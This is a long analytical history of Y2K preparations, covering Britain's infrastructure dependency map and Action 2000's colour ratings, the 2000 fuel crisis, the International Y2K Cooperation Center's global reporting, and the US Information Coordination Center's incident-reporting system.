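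A planner could trace further dependencies from any row. Power stations need fuel, for example, and the map had separate processes for coal, gas and nuclear fuel. A supermarket had to check the results from at least four bodies to find out whether it could open in January, and it could use the map to identify them.

Neither the NAO nor the government's review mentions that the map recorded how long a service could manage without its supplier, or which services used the same make of controller. Without this information, a planner could see that a shop needed deliveries, but not whether its shelves would be empty in a day or a month, and could not use the map to look for common-mode failures.

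The government later described the map as "essentially accurate". This is plausible because hundreds of organisations worked with it for more than a year and could have reported missing connections. But no essential service failed badly enough at the date change to test the map's predictions of how failures would spread.

### From the map to inspections

Action 2000 was responsible for turning the map into a programme of checks. It was a private company that the government had set up in September 1997 to warn small businesses about Y2K. Ministers wanted businesses to see it as independent, and chose Don Cruickshank, then the telephone industry's regulator, as its chairman. In March 1998 Action 2000 brought the operators of essential services together in the National Infrastructure Forum. The forum met every quarter from October 1998 to October 1999, and more than 850 people took part.

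For each sector, Action 2000 named a "responsible body", often the industry's regulator. This body commissioned an independent assessment, checked that it met a common standard and reported the results to the forum. In the United States, the President's Council relied mainly on companies' reports about themselves.

Action 2000 divided the assessments into three groups and started with the sectors that had the most interdependencies, such as the utilities. This was a sensible use of the map, because other sectors needed to know about electricity before they could finish their own plans. All the sectors had results by July 1999.

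Action 2000 published the results as colours:

| Colour | What the assessors had found |
|---|---|
| Blue | No risk of material disruption |
| Amber | Some risk, with an agreed plan to deal with it |
| Red | A severe risk that the organisation might not be able to correct in time |

A fourth code meant that assessors had too little information to decide. The colours described the risk to a service, so an organisation could be blue and still have minor date faults.

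In October 1998 the whole water industry was rated amber. Ofwat, the water regulator, commissioned three studies from independent engineers, who sent out questionnaires and visited sites. They read companies' test documents, questioned operating staff and watched some of the tests. They also looked at suppliers and contingency plans. When they found shortcomings, they came back to make sure the company had met the required standard. By June 1999 the whole industry was rated blue. A follow-up survey confirmed the rating in September, and Ofwat confirmed it again in December.

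Hyder, which supplied water to some 3 million people in Wales, used electronic equipment at most of its treatment works to measure out chemicals and monitor water quality. It spent £16 million on its Y2K programme. Hyder also distributed electricity, so it could check both the power supply and the water works that depended on it. Most water companies had to ask another company about their electricity supply, and Ofwat helped by coordinating its monitoring with the electricity and telephone regulators.

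Some assessments were less independent than the one for water. In financial services, the Financial Services Authority was both the responsible body and the assessor for most processes. The National Health Service (NHS) Executive helped to assess the hospitals it was responsible for, although the Audit Commission, an outside auditor, also checked them. The NAO itself assessed the Met Office, the national weather service, and had a seat on the forum's steering group. Its favourable view of the programme is therefore useful and well informed, but not fully independent.

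One engineering consultancy, WS Atkins, assessed all or part of seven sectors, including gas, telecommunications, railways and newspapers. Its staff were well placed to notice the same faulty device in several industries. But a gap in their knowledge or methods could have made them miss the same fault in all seven.

### Why outside dependencies came later

The map covered connections between sectors from the start, but the first ratings did not fully account for them. Assessors began with each organisation's own systems. During 1999 they added its supply chain, the wider infrastructure, changes in public behaviour, contingency plans and special arrangements for the New Year. From October the ratings included all of these.

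This order was largely unavoidable, because an assessor could not say much about a water company's risk from power cuts until somebody had assessed the electricity industry. Where two industries depended on each other, as electricity and telephones did, assessors had to start with one without the other's results, then check it again once they had assessed the other.

The drawback was that the meaning of the colours changed over time. A blue rating in January could rest on fewer checks than one in October, but the two looked the same to newspaper readers. The government might have avoided this by publishing two ratings for each sector, one for the sector's own systems and one for its outside dependencies. Ian Hugo of Taskforce 2000, an industry campaign, later made a similar point about the questionnaires that government departments filled in. He thought they were the best data he had come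 across, partly because their structure had stayed the same for two years.

Even the final ratings did not cover everything that essential services needed. They took account of foreign links for services used in Britain, such as imported food, but not for services that ended abroad, such as letters to other countries. The assessors could not get reliable enough information on foreign organisations. The ratings also left out most small businesses. An Action 2000 survey in August 1999 found that 27% of firms with 10 to 249 employees had an identifiable risk and were not taking all the recommended steps.

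A national map was also too coarse to show what would happen in a particular city. In Birmingham, 16 organisations, including the emergency services, utilities and transport companies, formed their own planning group. They assumed they would get little or no help from neighbouring areas, which might be in trouble on the same night. In September 1999 the group held an exercise of about five hours in which both landlines and mobile phones failed. The participants managed with radios, but learned that the radio network needed upgrading and staff needed more training. American power companies had found much the same in their drills, but the Birmingham exercise involved several kinds of service at once.

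### Whether to name the laggards

The sharpest criticism came from Robin Guenier, the head of Taskforce 2000. In July 1999 he called Action 2000's latest ratings a "fudge" and asked for "a naming and shaming", Tech Monitor reported. The previous government had funded support for Taskforce 2000 before ministers set up Action 2000, which took over the leading role.

Guenier had three complaints. First, Gwynneth Flower, Action 2000's managing director, had said in April that red ratings would be unacceptable by July, but the July report mentioned only a few financial institutions and local authorities rated red. Second, he argued that organisations rated amber were as vulnerable as those rated red with five months left. Third, Action 2000 was publishing its own analysis instead of the underlying figures, so outsiders could not check it.

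His second complaint went too far, because an amber organisation had an agreed plan to deal with its risks, while a red one might not be able to finish in time. The third was stronger, as the ratings of local authorities show. In July 1999, 93% of them were amber and only 6% were blue. By October all of them were blue. Councils may well have finished a great deal of work in between, because the deadline was close and they knew that auditors were watching. The Audit Commission had assessed every council in England and ordered extra audits of 91 that seemed to be at risk or had not supplied enough information. But assessors under pressure to report success could have produced the same jump by becoming more lenient. Readers who saw only the colours could not tell these explanations apart.

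Tech Monitor reported a more specific objection from Hugo. Action 2000 had given the Highways Agency an all-clear in April, but he said the people responsible for Britain's roads had not even finished listing their embedded systems (chips built into equipment) by the end of 1998.

Members of Parliament agreed with part of the criticism. In the summer of 1999 the Committee of Public Accounts recommended naming any body that still posed a risk of material disruption. It also wanted people to be able to find out how their local services were doing.

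The government replied that it already had a policy of naming organisations, which it called "granularity". Action 2000 warned organisations that it would publicly identify those that failed to reach the standard, and the government believed this helped because nobody wanted to be the only laggard in a sector. By November 1999 Action 2000 was publishing results for individual organisations in most sectors on its website. The NAO named some of the last organisations outstanding, including the Scottish airline Loganair and Manchester's tram system, which had not yet completed independent assessments.

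This met much of the committee's request, but rather late for a customer who might have wanted to find another supplier. In the last months of the year, companies resisted Action 2000's requests to publish more. In December, Action 2000 paid for a page in 600 regional and local newspapers, with statements on readiness and the telephone numbers of local services.

### Repairs and faults that the colours missed

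In early August 1999 London Electricity gave customers with prepayment meters new electronic keys. Customers used the keys to load the electricity they had paid for, and the new keys also contained software to make the meters ready for 2000. Some keys failed to credit the customer's payment, and others corrupted the meter completely. About 2,000 customers lost their electricity for a few days, although the company quickly sent out repair teams.

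This was a common-mode failure caused by the Y2K repairs themselves, five months before the date change. It does not prove that the electricity industry's rating was wrong, because the grid kept working and the government aimed to prevent "material disruption" to essential services. Several days without electricity was material to the households affected, but a national rating cannot reveal the risk of a fault on that scale. Assessors checking that repairs are complete may also not consider whether they are safe.

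By the end of November 1999, all 25 sectors were blue. In April 2000, Beckett told Parliament that the effect on essential services had been "very slight" (Hansard, 2000). The sectors kept working, so the ratings were right about what they were meant to measure.

The ratings were less informative about faults that did not stop a service. The assessors had rated every NHS organisation blue by October 1999, but PathLAN errors still occurred in tests for Down's syndrome. The laboratories kept sending out results, so nobody saw any disruption. The trouble with HSBC's card terminals came a few weeks after the financial sector was rated fully blue, and most people could still pay by other means. In both cases the sector as a whole performed in line with its rating, but some people who relied on it received bad service.

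### Fuel protests, five months after the warning

In April 2000 the government's review warned that the map would go out of date unless somebody maintained it. Businesses had asked the government not to lose the work, and Beckett said that month that the mapping would be "of lasting benefit" (Hansard, 2000). But the review recommended only that the government take the map into account in contingency planning, a weaker commitment than paying someone to update it.

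A good opportunity to use the map came in September, when protesters angry about fuel prices blockaded oil refineries and depots. The cause had nothing to do with computers, but a dependency map should be just as useful whatever starts the failure. The Continuity Forum's *Fuel Crisis Report* describes how the trouble spread:

1. After five days the protesters had blocked six of Britain's eight refineries. Petrol stations kept small stocks and relied on up to three deliveries a day, so about half of them had closed by 12 September.
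2. London bus companies cut services because they lacked fuel and because drivers could not get to work. More people took the Underground, which became overcrowded.
3. Hospital staff had the same trouble getting to work. Several hospitals cancelled routine operations, and one ran out of stitches. The government put the NHS on "red alert" for the first time in 11 years.
4. Supermarkets also depended on daily deliveries. Shoppers who feared shortages bought more than usual, and some shops ran out of bread and milk.

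The 1998 map linked food supply to transport fuel. The size of the crisis depended on details the map was less likely to include, such as how often tankers visited petrol stations and how nurses travelled to work. In 1999, assessors had started to consider how the public would behave, but only for the New Year.

The government had to decide who should get the little fuel that remained. It ordered oil companies to supply 298 priority petrol stations and listed the industries and services that could use them first. A current map would have helped the government write that list, because it could have shown the less obvious services that hospitals and food shops depended on.

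Sources disagree about whether the Y2K work helped in the fuel crisis. Beckett told Parliament in November that many companies had drawn on their Y2K continuity plans, and she singled out the health service and large fuel suppliers (Hansard, 2000). Power, reviewing the crisis for a risk management magazine, wrote that companies had planned for fuel shortages in late 1999 but seemed to have forgotten those plans within months. Both could be right about different companies. Beckett was defending a programme she had run, though she named the kinds of organisation that had benefited.

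Beckett credited individual organisations' plans and did not mention the map, nor does the Continuity Forum's account of the government's response. Officials may have consulted it without saying so, but ministers had recently promised lasting benefits from the mapping and had good reason to mention it if it had been useful. The Continuity Forum reports that at the end of September, ministers, the police, trade unions, oil companies and haulage firms signed an agreement to keep fuel moving in any future blockade.

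### Making a map again

Later disasters suggest that the knowledge collected in 1998 did not last. *Infrastructure interdependency analysis* (Bloomfield, Chozos and Nobles, 2009), a study for three British public bodies, looked at the floods of summer 2007. The forecasts had generally been good, but organisations had not properly understood how their services depended on each other. In parts of Hull, floodwater cut off electricity to the pumps meant to keep water out, which led to more flooding.

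A map of 58 national processes could not have shown which substation supplied which pump, even if someone had kept it up to date. Bloomfield and colleagues also found that even well-informed utility companies had often encountered dependencies they did not expect. In one set of press reports on British infrastructure failures, 19 of 125 incidents had spread from one infrastructure to another. Bloomfield and colleagues noted that it was unclear who was responsible for collecting such data.

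The Cabinet Office published its *Sector Resilience Plan for Critical Infrastructure* in 2010, twelve years after it had commissioned a map of the connections between sectors. The plan, which it called a "first iteration", covered nine infrastructure sectors. It acknowledged many interdependencies between them but concentrated on the most critical assets within each.

By April 2023 the government was building a new map, the CNI Knowledge Base (CNI stands for critical national infrastructure). The NCSC's *Improving our understanding of Critical National Infrastructure*, a leaflet from the National Cyber Security Centre, explains how the department in charge of each sector collects the data:

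1. It lists the essential functions that the sector provides.
2. It identifies the systems that provide each function.
3. It judges how badly the sector would suffer if a system failed.
4. It identifies the supporting systems, the organisations that run them and the relationships between them.
5. It judges the effects on other sectors.

Officials can then view the infrastructure on a geographical map or as a network. Like Ernst & Young, the departments start from what the country needs, but they also identify the particular systems and organisations that provide it. Officials should therefore be able to look for a single system or organisation that supports several functions, which would reveal some of the shared causes of failure that a map of processes leaves out. A database is also easier to update than a published report, if departments keep sending new data.

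Only officials with security clearance can see the new map, whereas in 1998 anyone could read the old one. The secrecy is reasonable because a detailed list of the country's weak points would help an attacker. But it also means that a hospital cannot use the map for its own planning, and a company that knows of a connection cannot see that the map omits it. The government can reduce the second problem by asking companies to check the entries about themselves.

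### Canada's study of infrastructure failures

Canada also studied its dependencies before the date change. In October 1998 the prime minister appointed a coordinator for Y2K contingency planning, and the defence department created a national planning group under that coordinator, according to the House of Commons of Canada. The group wrote a report called *Canadian Infrastructures and their Dependencies*.

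Harrop (2002), in *Creating Trust in Critical Network Infrastructures*, drew heavily on that report for a study of telecommunications. The planning group's aims, in order of priority, were to prevent deaths, meet communities' basic needs, keep business running and maintain confidence in government. Harrop explains what the electricity, oil and gas, transport, food and health care sectors each use telecommunications for. Hospitals, for example, sent prescriptions to pharmacies mainly by telephone.

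Harrop's account also includes timings, which the descriptions of the British map lack. Canada had about 3,600 telephone switches. The loss of a large one could cut off 100,000 telephone lines and 3,000 data lines, and full repair could take about a week, though a mobile switch could fill in. All switches had batteries, and major exchanges had generators with fuel for several days. A planner could compare these figures with the likely length of a power cut to estimate when the telephones would start to fail. Harrop judged in 2002 that most of the group's work was still valid.

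The Canadian work was also incomplete. James Harlick had directed Y2K planning in the prime minister's department, and by July 2001 he was helping to run a new office for infrastructure protection. That month he praised the Y2K work to senators but said it needed updating and expanding (Senate of Canada, *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on Defence and Security*, 2001). He said the federal government still had no complete map of its own critical infrastructure and knew least about its computer systems.

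## The International Y2K Cooperation Center

Britain's assessors could not get reliable information about foreign organisations. From February 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC) tried to provide this for every country. It had no inspectors and relied on one official in each country, the national Y2K coordinator, to describe the preparations there. It shared the answers as widely as it could. The IYCC correctly forecast that the date change would cause few serious disruptions, but its list of the smaller faults was far from complete.

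### A meeting at eight weeks' notice

The IYCC grew out of the UN's Working Group on Informatics, a committee that normally dealt with diplomats' access to databases and e-mail. Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador to the UN, chaired the group. It had discussed Y2K since 1996, but Kamal did not realise until 1998 how few countries were talking to their neighbours and trading partners about it. With eight weeks' notice, he invited national Y2K coordinators to a conference in New York on 11 December 1998. CIO's *International Intrigue* reported that such a conference usually took a year or two to arrange.

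The World Bank helped pay for the meeting, and representatives of more than 120 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *International cooperation in the field of informatics* (1999). Many of the representatives had only just been appointed. *The Millennium Bug & Development* (Amenta and Alfred, 1999) describes a World Bank survey of 139 developing countries in late 1998, in which only 39.5% had both a coordinator and a plan. Another 38 countries appointed coordinators after the meeting.

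Joseph Connor, the UN's head of management, warned the delegates that Y2K could cause many failures around the world at once, and that bad data could start a "domino effect" (United Nations, 1998). The organisers gave everyone a directory of the coordinators so that they could telephone each other directly. "We don't have time for the normal diplomatic procedures," said Koskinen, who attended for the United States.

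The delegates wanted a permanent office to coordinate their work, and the IYCC opened two months later. The World Bank funded it, several governments contributed in kind, and it worked under the auspices of Kamal's group, but it was never officially part of the UN or the Bank. According to the IYCC, this let it approach governments with the backing of both institutions while avoiding the delays that formal status might have caused. It also left the IYCC dependent on governments' goodwill. Its first forecast did not rank Russia, for instance, because Russia had published nothing about its progress in time.

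### Five staff and 170 coordinators

Bruce McConnell, who had run information policy at OMB, directed the IYCC. He had a staff of five, as he recalled in CIO's *Shared Problems, Shared Solutions*, and a budget of $1 million. A steering committee of governments oversaw the work. Most of the cooperation took place in regional groups. Bulgaria's national coordinator, for example, led the group for Eastern Europe and Central Asia, and Mexico's led the one for Central America and the Caribbean.

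Regional groups made sense because countries depend on their neighbours for many things. Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands shared an electricity grid, and some African countries bought power from a neighbour. Small Caribbean islands depended heavily on ships for food, so their group paid more attention to shipping than the others did. Cuba attended all of the Caribbean group's sessions and offered to host the next one, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Chairman of Working Group on Informatics* (1999).

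There were 45 conferences in eight regions. *Koskinen Remarks to APEC Y2K Symposium* explains that the IYCC supplied speakers and the World Bank helped coordinators to attend. A second global meeting followed in June 1999, and the United Nations (1999) expected coordinators from more than 170 countries to attend. Kamal complained there that the attention given to banking and aviation had left too little for shipping and health.

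These meetings brought together people who knew about particular links between countries, but the IYCC did not turn that knowledge into a dependency map. Its forecasts and website described the state of each industry, or of each industry within a country, not what one country needed from another.

### Bulletins and coloured squares

The IYCC e-mailed a bulletin to more than 400 people about every ten days, and its website grew to over 3,000 pages. McConnell believed that without information "markets will assume the worst", so the center pressed countries to publish details of their readiness.

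The Center built the Global Status Watch for the date change. Coordinators filled in a standard form, and the website showed a colour for each industry in each country, from energy and communications to transport and government services. KnowNet's *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000*, a reprinted news agency story, explains that New Zealand would be the first industrialised country to enter 2000, 13 hours ahead of Greenwich, so other countries might learn from what happened there. Clare Pinder, who ran New Zealand's Y2K commission, was thinking of the 1996 leap-year fault, which hit an aluminium plant in New Zealand and then its sister plant in Tasmania two hours later.

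Coordinators from ten countries, the World Bank, the UN and others held five conference calls between 1 and 4 January, according to the timetable in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Y2K Situation in Japan Update* (2000). By 3 January, 135 countries had reported that everything was green. In total, 159 countries eventually reported.

That weekend the network also passed on a warning about a kidney dialysis machine made by a Swedish company. On Saturday 1 January, somebody in Scotland noticed that the machine was not disinfecting itself properly, which could have infected the next patient. The IYCC's health team picked this up and the center alerted its contacts around the world, McConnell reported in the U.S. State Department's *McConnell on Global Effects of Y2K* (2000). British officials said on the 4 January conference call that the fault did not seem to be related to Y2K. The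 warning was still worth sending because every hospital with the same machine needed to know about the danger.

### Three forecasts

The IYCC published three forecasts between September and December 1999. In the first, it predicted many errors but only a limited effect on national infrastructure. In the last, which covered nine kinds of infrastructure and service, it expected most of them to work about as well in early January as usual, Government Executive (1999) reported. It cited the repairs, the limited use of digital controls in most infrastructure, and people's ability to cope. It saw a medium to high risk of errors in health care and government services. According to Scoop's *Y2K Will Have Only 'Moderate' Impact*, it also warned of "degraded performance" in services such as electricity.

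The forecasts were right about the big infrastructures and about where the faults would occur. Government services reported the most faults in January, followed by health care. The IYCC knew of no injuries from the dialysis machines.

One of McConnell's own predictions was less successful. In November he told Route Fifty's *Beat The Clock* (1999) that the main danger was lingering economic trouble as the connections between electronic systems got worse, rather than power cuts. No such trouble had appeared by the time the IYCC published its final report the following February.

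### Whether national coordinators knew best

In that report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center concluded that coordinators' predictions had "almost invariably" been more accurate than those of outside organisations. Outsiders had dismissed the coordinators as self-serving. The Center thought coordinators had good reason to be cautious, because the public would hold them responsible if they promised too much.

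The outcome is a weak test of how much the coordinators knew. No country had a serious failure, so every coordinator who predicted none was right, including any who knew very little. If one coordinator had visited all the country's power stations and another had visited none, and both forecast an uninterrupted supply, their records would be identical. The outcome does count against outsiders who expected widespread failures, such as Gartner with its 66% figure for Russia.

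Coordinators also had newer information than outsiders. The IYCC admitted that public reports were often weeks or months old, so outsiders missed many of the late repairs. A fair comparison would use forecasts that both groups made in the same week, but the IYCC's lesson on self-reporting does not include such a comparison.

Small faults make a better test because they did happen. On 15 December 1999, Malaysia reported that about 4% of its hospitals' medical devices were not ready: 192 that staff could override by hand, 451 that needed an upgrade and 524 that needed replacing. The faults appeared in January as expected, mostly as wrong dates on machines that still worked, so Malaysian officials evidently knew their hospitals well.

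But some outsiders who visited countries and asked people there did well too. Jacquelyn Williams-Bridgers, the State Department's inspector general, told Congress in October 1999 that her office had visited 31 countries. She thought South Africa was unlikely to have serious power cuts, partly because most of its main power stations used analogue controls. She expected Y2K to make little difference in Nigeria because power cuts were already so common there. Much of this came from local officials and companies, so her reports partly repeated the coordinators' own information. Her general conclusion, that failures were likely in any region and at any level of wealth, was so broad that it could hardly have been wrong.

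At least one person close to the IYCC made a badly wrong prediction. James Bond, who coordinated Y2K work at the World Bank, said 1 January would "unleash a chain of problems that will touch everyone on the planet".

### The Finnish gas company

The IYCC gave the Finnish gas company as its example of a well-placed source. In early 1999 CIA director George Tenet suggested that Y2K might interrupt energy supplies in Europe, which got more than a third of its natural gas from Russia. The Jamestown Foundation noted that Gazprom, the Russian gas producer, had apparently not finished dealing with the problem. The Finnish company, which depended completely on Russian gas, publicly and correctly dismissed the concern.

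The company, Gasum, bought its gas from Gazprom and its subsidiaries, so it had a strong motive to find out how the pipelines worked and was much better placed to ask than a foreign intelligence agency.

However, Gasum was not a neutral observer. Gazprom's *Helsinki hosts celebrations dedicated to 30-year anniversary of Russian gas deliveries* (2004) describes it as a Russian-Finnish joint venture. It would have wanted to reassure its customers whether or not it had checked. Its ownership may also have given it better information, but one correct forecast is not enough to tell how much it knew.

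The example also supports the IYCC's argument less well than it seems to, because Gasum was a foreign customer judging its Russian supplier, not a Russian official reporting on Russia. It is better evidence for asking the people who depend on a service than for trusting the people who run it. In Sri Lanka, by contrast, a supplier wrongly certified that a hospital's only 24-hour heart monitor was ready for 2000, and the part that analysed the recordings became unusable.

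### Thirty-two countries with nothing to report

According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 32 countries listed no incidents on the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, even though news outlets had reported some in those countries. They included Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway. None of these six has an entry in the center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide*, a country-by-country list published on 3 February 2000.

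McConnell had already suggested an explanation on the conference call of 4 January. Japan's coordinator said that institutions in even the most remote parts of Japan had to report anything that might be a Y2K fault, and asked what other countries did. McConnell replied that most had probably passed on only the serious faults, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000). He thought Japan might have the most complete system.

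The February list fits this explanation. Its totals reflect how hard each country looked more than how much went wrong. Japan had collected 47 faults and Sweden, which also had a thorough system, had collected 87, while most other entries describe one or two. But even Sweden and Japan cannot have counted in the same way, since Sweden's total was about ten faults per million people and Japan's was fewer than 0.4. At those rates, Britain, with about 59 million people, would have had between 20 and nearly 600 faults.

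The United States had three entries, which did not include the delay to Medicare payments. When each country reports only on itself, the list can also miss effects on other countries. Zambia reported that a date fault had cut off telephone traffic with Malawi, but Malawi had no entry.

The Senate committee pointed out that companies and governments had no incentive to announce faults they could quietly fix. The IYCC described its list of faults as a sample and acknowledged that there had probably been many more.

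The main finding, that no country lost a critical service for long, still holds, because nobody could have hidden a national emergency. An "all green" report was therefore good evidence that a country had no serious disruptions, but a blank entry was almost useless for judging small faults, because officials might have found none or might not have looked.

Some faults also went undetected in January, such as the PathLAN errors, which were discovered only after the IYCC had closed on 1 March.

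### Eighteen lessons in six weeks

On the January call, participants disagreed about how soon the IYCC should evaluate its work. The World Bank's coordinator suggested March, and somebody doubted that four weeks was long enough to write a credible report. Japan's coordinator thought an early report mattered more than waiting for the leap day. The 83-page report came out on 16 February. Four independent reviewers had read drafts, but many of the people who judged the network had belonged to it, since the national coordinators also read drafts and the steering committee approved the report.

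The report ends with 18 lessons:

| Subject | Lessons |
|---|---|
| Strategy | A common threat and dependence across borders made countries cooperate; networks and shared information work; late starters can catch up; infrastructures are both connected and resilient; leadership is vital, but some institutions act faster than others; public and private bodies can work together; people can manage technology |
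| Information | Facts build confidence; self-reports are valuable; sources close to a problem are better; details matter; public information lags behind events; "information cartels" have marginal value |
| Management | Explain the work in plain English; organisations cannot function without information technology; know your systems and suppliers; prepare for risks and test the plans; put essential services before minor faults |

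The IYCC used the term "information cartels" for the databases on Y2K readiness that many organisations built and kept to themselves, usually because they feared lawsuits or wanted to protect security. It found that the databases' value depended on what they recorded. A list of test results for medical devices helped its owners find particular machines to fix, but a catalogue of airports' readiness plans was usually no more accurate than public information, and sometimes less accurate.

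The IYCC gave no figures for this difference, but it is plausible. A dialysis machine's test results stay valid until someone changes the machine, while an airport's plans may be out of date in a month. If so, the secrecy did the most harm where the data was best, because hospitals with the same device could not learn from each other's tests.

### How much a quiet date change can prove

The IYCC's lesson most relevant to cascades is that "infrastructures are both connected and resilient." Its evidence was that operators had handled Y2K problems in critical infrastructure without interrupting service to the public. This is some evidence of resilience, but it is weaker than it sounds. Service may have continued because operators contained faults in important places, which would show resilience, or simply because few faults occurred there.

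McConnell's own account tends to support the second. On 3 January he told reporters that most countries did not use vulnerable digital controls to produce electricity or run telephone networks. Computers there mainly supplied information to managers, so a fault might "gum up the works" without stopping the service. He conceded that experts might have overestimated the risk to infrastructure "by a little bit". A power station with no date-sensitive controls would have kept running through the date change even if the grid around it was fragile.

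Learning about resilience requires looking at places where something important failed, and the February list includes a few. A power station in Kazakhstan could not afford new computers, so its staff ran it by hand, controlling 250 devices at each generating unit. Old communications software delayed payments at two of Sudan's ten main banks by two days. The telephone link between Zambia and Malawi failed. None of these failures is known to have spread.

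That is encouraging, but a handful of cases cannot rule out a substantial risk. If ten independent failures each had a 26% chance of spreading, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them spread, since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05. So if ten failures occur and none spreads, the upper limit on each one's risk of spreading is about 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. With fifty such failures, the limit would fall to about 6%.

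Connor's warning in December 1998 was about many failures at once, so even fifty separate failures would not have tested it. Conditions were also unusually good, with low demand for electricity over a holiday weekend and thousands of extra staff on standby. A nationwide power cut in Brazil in March 1999, unrelated to Y2K, had shown that large grids could still fail.

Comparisons between countries also do not settle whether the spending was necessary. The IYCC calculated what 50 countries had spent on Y2K, adjusted for how many automated systems they had. The index ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, yet neither country had serious disruptions. Critics concluded that the high spenders had wasted money. The IYCC answered that countries that started late paid much less for the same work. Correcting a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but only a few cents later, and by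 then engineers also knew which devices were worth checking. This explains the lower costs well, but the results would have been the same if many of the systems had needed little repair. Fault counts do not help, because Sweden spent the most and also reported the most faults.

The coordinators had discussed keeping their network going to spread internet access, though the World Bank's coordinator pointed out that many such programmes already existed. The network instead became one of senior government technology officials from more than 100 countries, under Kamal's old working group. They chose information security as their first project, and after the "I Love You" virus spread worldwide in 2000, they began by comparing countries' laws on computer crime.

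## The Information Coordination Center during and after the date change

The IYCC left each country to track its own industries over the New Year. The United States did this from the Information Coordination Center (ICC), a temporary operations centre near the White House that cost about $50 million. Its staff would quickly have learned of a serious failure in any major American industry, but they had no reliable way to notice small faults with a shared cause in different industries.

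### Why existing centres were not enough

The federal government already had about 15 emergency operations centres, in agencies such as the State Department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Koskinen thought none of them could collect reports on computer systems from every level of government, private industry and other countries, as Dorobek reported in *On New Year's Eve, he'll be at the epicenter of Y2K action*.

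Staff at the existing centres were used to emergencies in a limited area. Koskinen's examples in *The Interview* were a hurricane, which might affect five states, and a tornado, which might affect two. The date change would reach every state and some 180 countries in about a day. Taking over an existing centre would also have left it unable to deal with any other emergency that weekend.

President Clinton created the ICC on 14 June 1999 by amending Executive Order 13073, *Year 2000 Conversion*. Its director was Peter Kind, a retired lieutenant general who had run the Army's information systems for command and communications in the early 1990s. He had about six months to find staff, agree a budget and build a reporting system. The staff grew from about 20 in August to between 175 and 200 over the New Year, many of them on loan from federal agencies.

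The center's estimated cost rose from $40 million in July 1999 to $50 million by the end of the year. Route Fifty's *Y2K center director calls its closing lost opportunity* (2000) gave a figure of $47 million.

The ICC could not give orders. Clinton's order allowed it to help agencies restore failed systems if necessary, but Koskinen told senators that it would not provide technical help itself and would instead tell the responsible agencies what had happened and leave the response to them. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, whose staff had their own desk at the ICC, pointed out that many senior officials were in the building and could have made decisions quickly in a crisis.

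### How a report reached the centre

Suppose a town's water department had trouble on 1 January. Its report would have gone through these steps:

1. The department decided how serious the trouble was and reported it to the state. About 750 local governments also entered reports directly into the ICC's web-based system.
2. The state reviewed its local reports and entered a status for the state as a whole.
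3. One of FEMA's ten regional centres checked the state's report. If a state sent nothing, the regional centre called to ask.
4. At the ICC, staff at the drinking water desk compared the report with telephone calls, e-mails and news stories. There were 24 such desks, each led by one or more agencies.
5. The desk sent a summary to Kind and Koskinen, who briefed the public.

Industries reported to the ICC more directly. NERC, the power companies' reliability council, sent its reports from the Energy Department's operations centre, where it worked alongside oil and gas associations. To track other countries, the ICC used embassy reports and the IYCC's Global Status Watch, which an ICC contractor ran.

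Everyone used the same three colours:

| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | Service was normal, even if something had gone wrong |
| Yellow | An incident had reduced capacity or service |
| Red | An incident had significantly reduced capacity or service |

The ICC presumed that each industry's status was green. Contributors had to file reports twice a day, but they needed to describe only incidents that might change the colour. They had to include these incidents whatever the cause, which was sensible because an operator often cannot tell at first whether a date fault caused the problem.

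The ICC set a threshold for "reportable failures" because minor reports could have overwhelmed it, according to Umpleby (2001) in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*. The threshold kept the number of reports manageable. Koskinen explained in Route Fifty's *Center will monitor global Y2K status* that some computer problem is almost always occurring somewhere, so "normal" could not mean that everything worked.

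But most small faults fell below the threshold. Kind encouraged people to describe these in the form's remarks section. He told GAO's observers that the response was "mixed", with some organisations describing many minor faults and others writing nothing.

Kind also planned to pass on reports automatically. Each agency would specify in advance what information it needed, and the system would send matching reports as soon as someone approved them. This would save time for an agency that knew which other industries it relied on, but one that had overlooked a dependency would not know to request the relevant reports.

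### Two small faults with one cause

Umpleby reports that only six to eight manufacturers made SCADA systems, which operators use to monitor and control distant equipment. Electricity and water networks, gas pipelines, chemical plants and steel mills used these systems. Faults were easier to find and repair because there were so few manufacturers, but a fault that one manufacturer missed could have appeared in several industries.

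Imagine that a waterworks in Ohio and a gas pipeline company in Pennsylvania use the same SCADA system. At midnight the pumping schedule disappears at both sites. Staff notice and run the pumps by hand, so no customer loses water or gas.

Both organisations can correctly report green. The waterworks leaves the remarks blank, and the pipeline company writes "schedule re-entered manually". At the ICC, the water desk sees nothing unusual and the energy desk sees one trivial remark. A waterworks in California with the same system has three hours until midnight, but nobody knows it needs a warning.

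The ICC's chances would have been better with more serious failures:

| What happens | What the ICC sees | Could its staff connect the two? |
|---|---|---|
| Both sites keep supplying customers by hand | Two green reports, perhaps with a remark | Very unlikely |
| Both sites lose some capacity | Yellow reports at two desks | Yes, if someone calls both sites and compares the equipment |
| A power cut is followed by telephone failures in the same city | Trouble at the energy desk, then at the communications desk | Probably, from the times and places |

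The ICC was better prepared for the third case, a cascade, than for the first, a common-mode failure that two alert crews masked by doing their jobs well. In a cascade, each failure would reduce service and the reports would arrive in order.

Published descriptions of the form mention entries for status and remarks, but none for the make and model of failed equipment. Adding one would have been an easy improvement, because the reports were already in a database and a computer could have searched those marked green for matching equipment. The search would have worked only if operators had reported faults they had already dealt with.

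### Trouble in rehearsal

The ICC's first two tests, one internal and one with federal agencies, revealed problems. Koskinen said the system had problems routing information, and some agency officials found that filing a report took longer than they had expected. The Senate committee recorded more problems with the reporting system in the December exercise but did not describe them. This was worrying so late in the year because the ICC's main job was to pass on information.

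The system worked much better during the date change itself. The ICC began monitoring at 6 a.m. Washington time on 31 December, when it was midnight in New Zealand. GAO had observers at the ICC and at all ten FEMA regional centres, and Willemssen told Congress that reporting had generally worked as expected.

The staff also looked for problems that nobody had reported. After an internet site described a fault in a hospital dispensing system, a health official at the ICC asked the Food and Drug Administration to investigate, and the agency found that the story was false. The Small Business Administration's staff asked their regional offices about problems at small firms.

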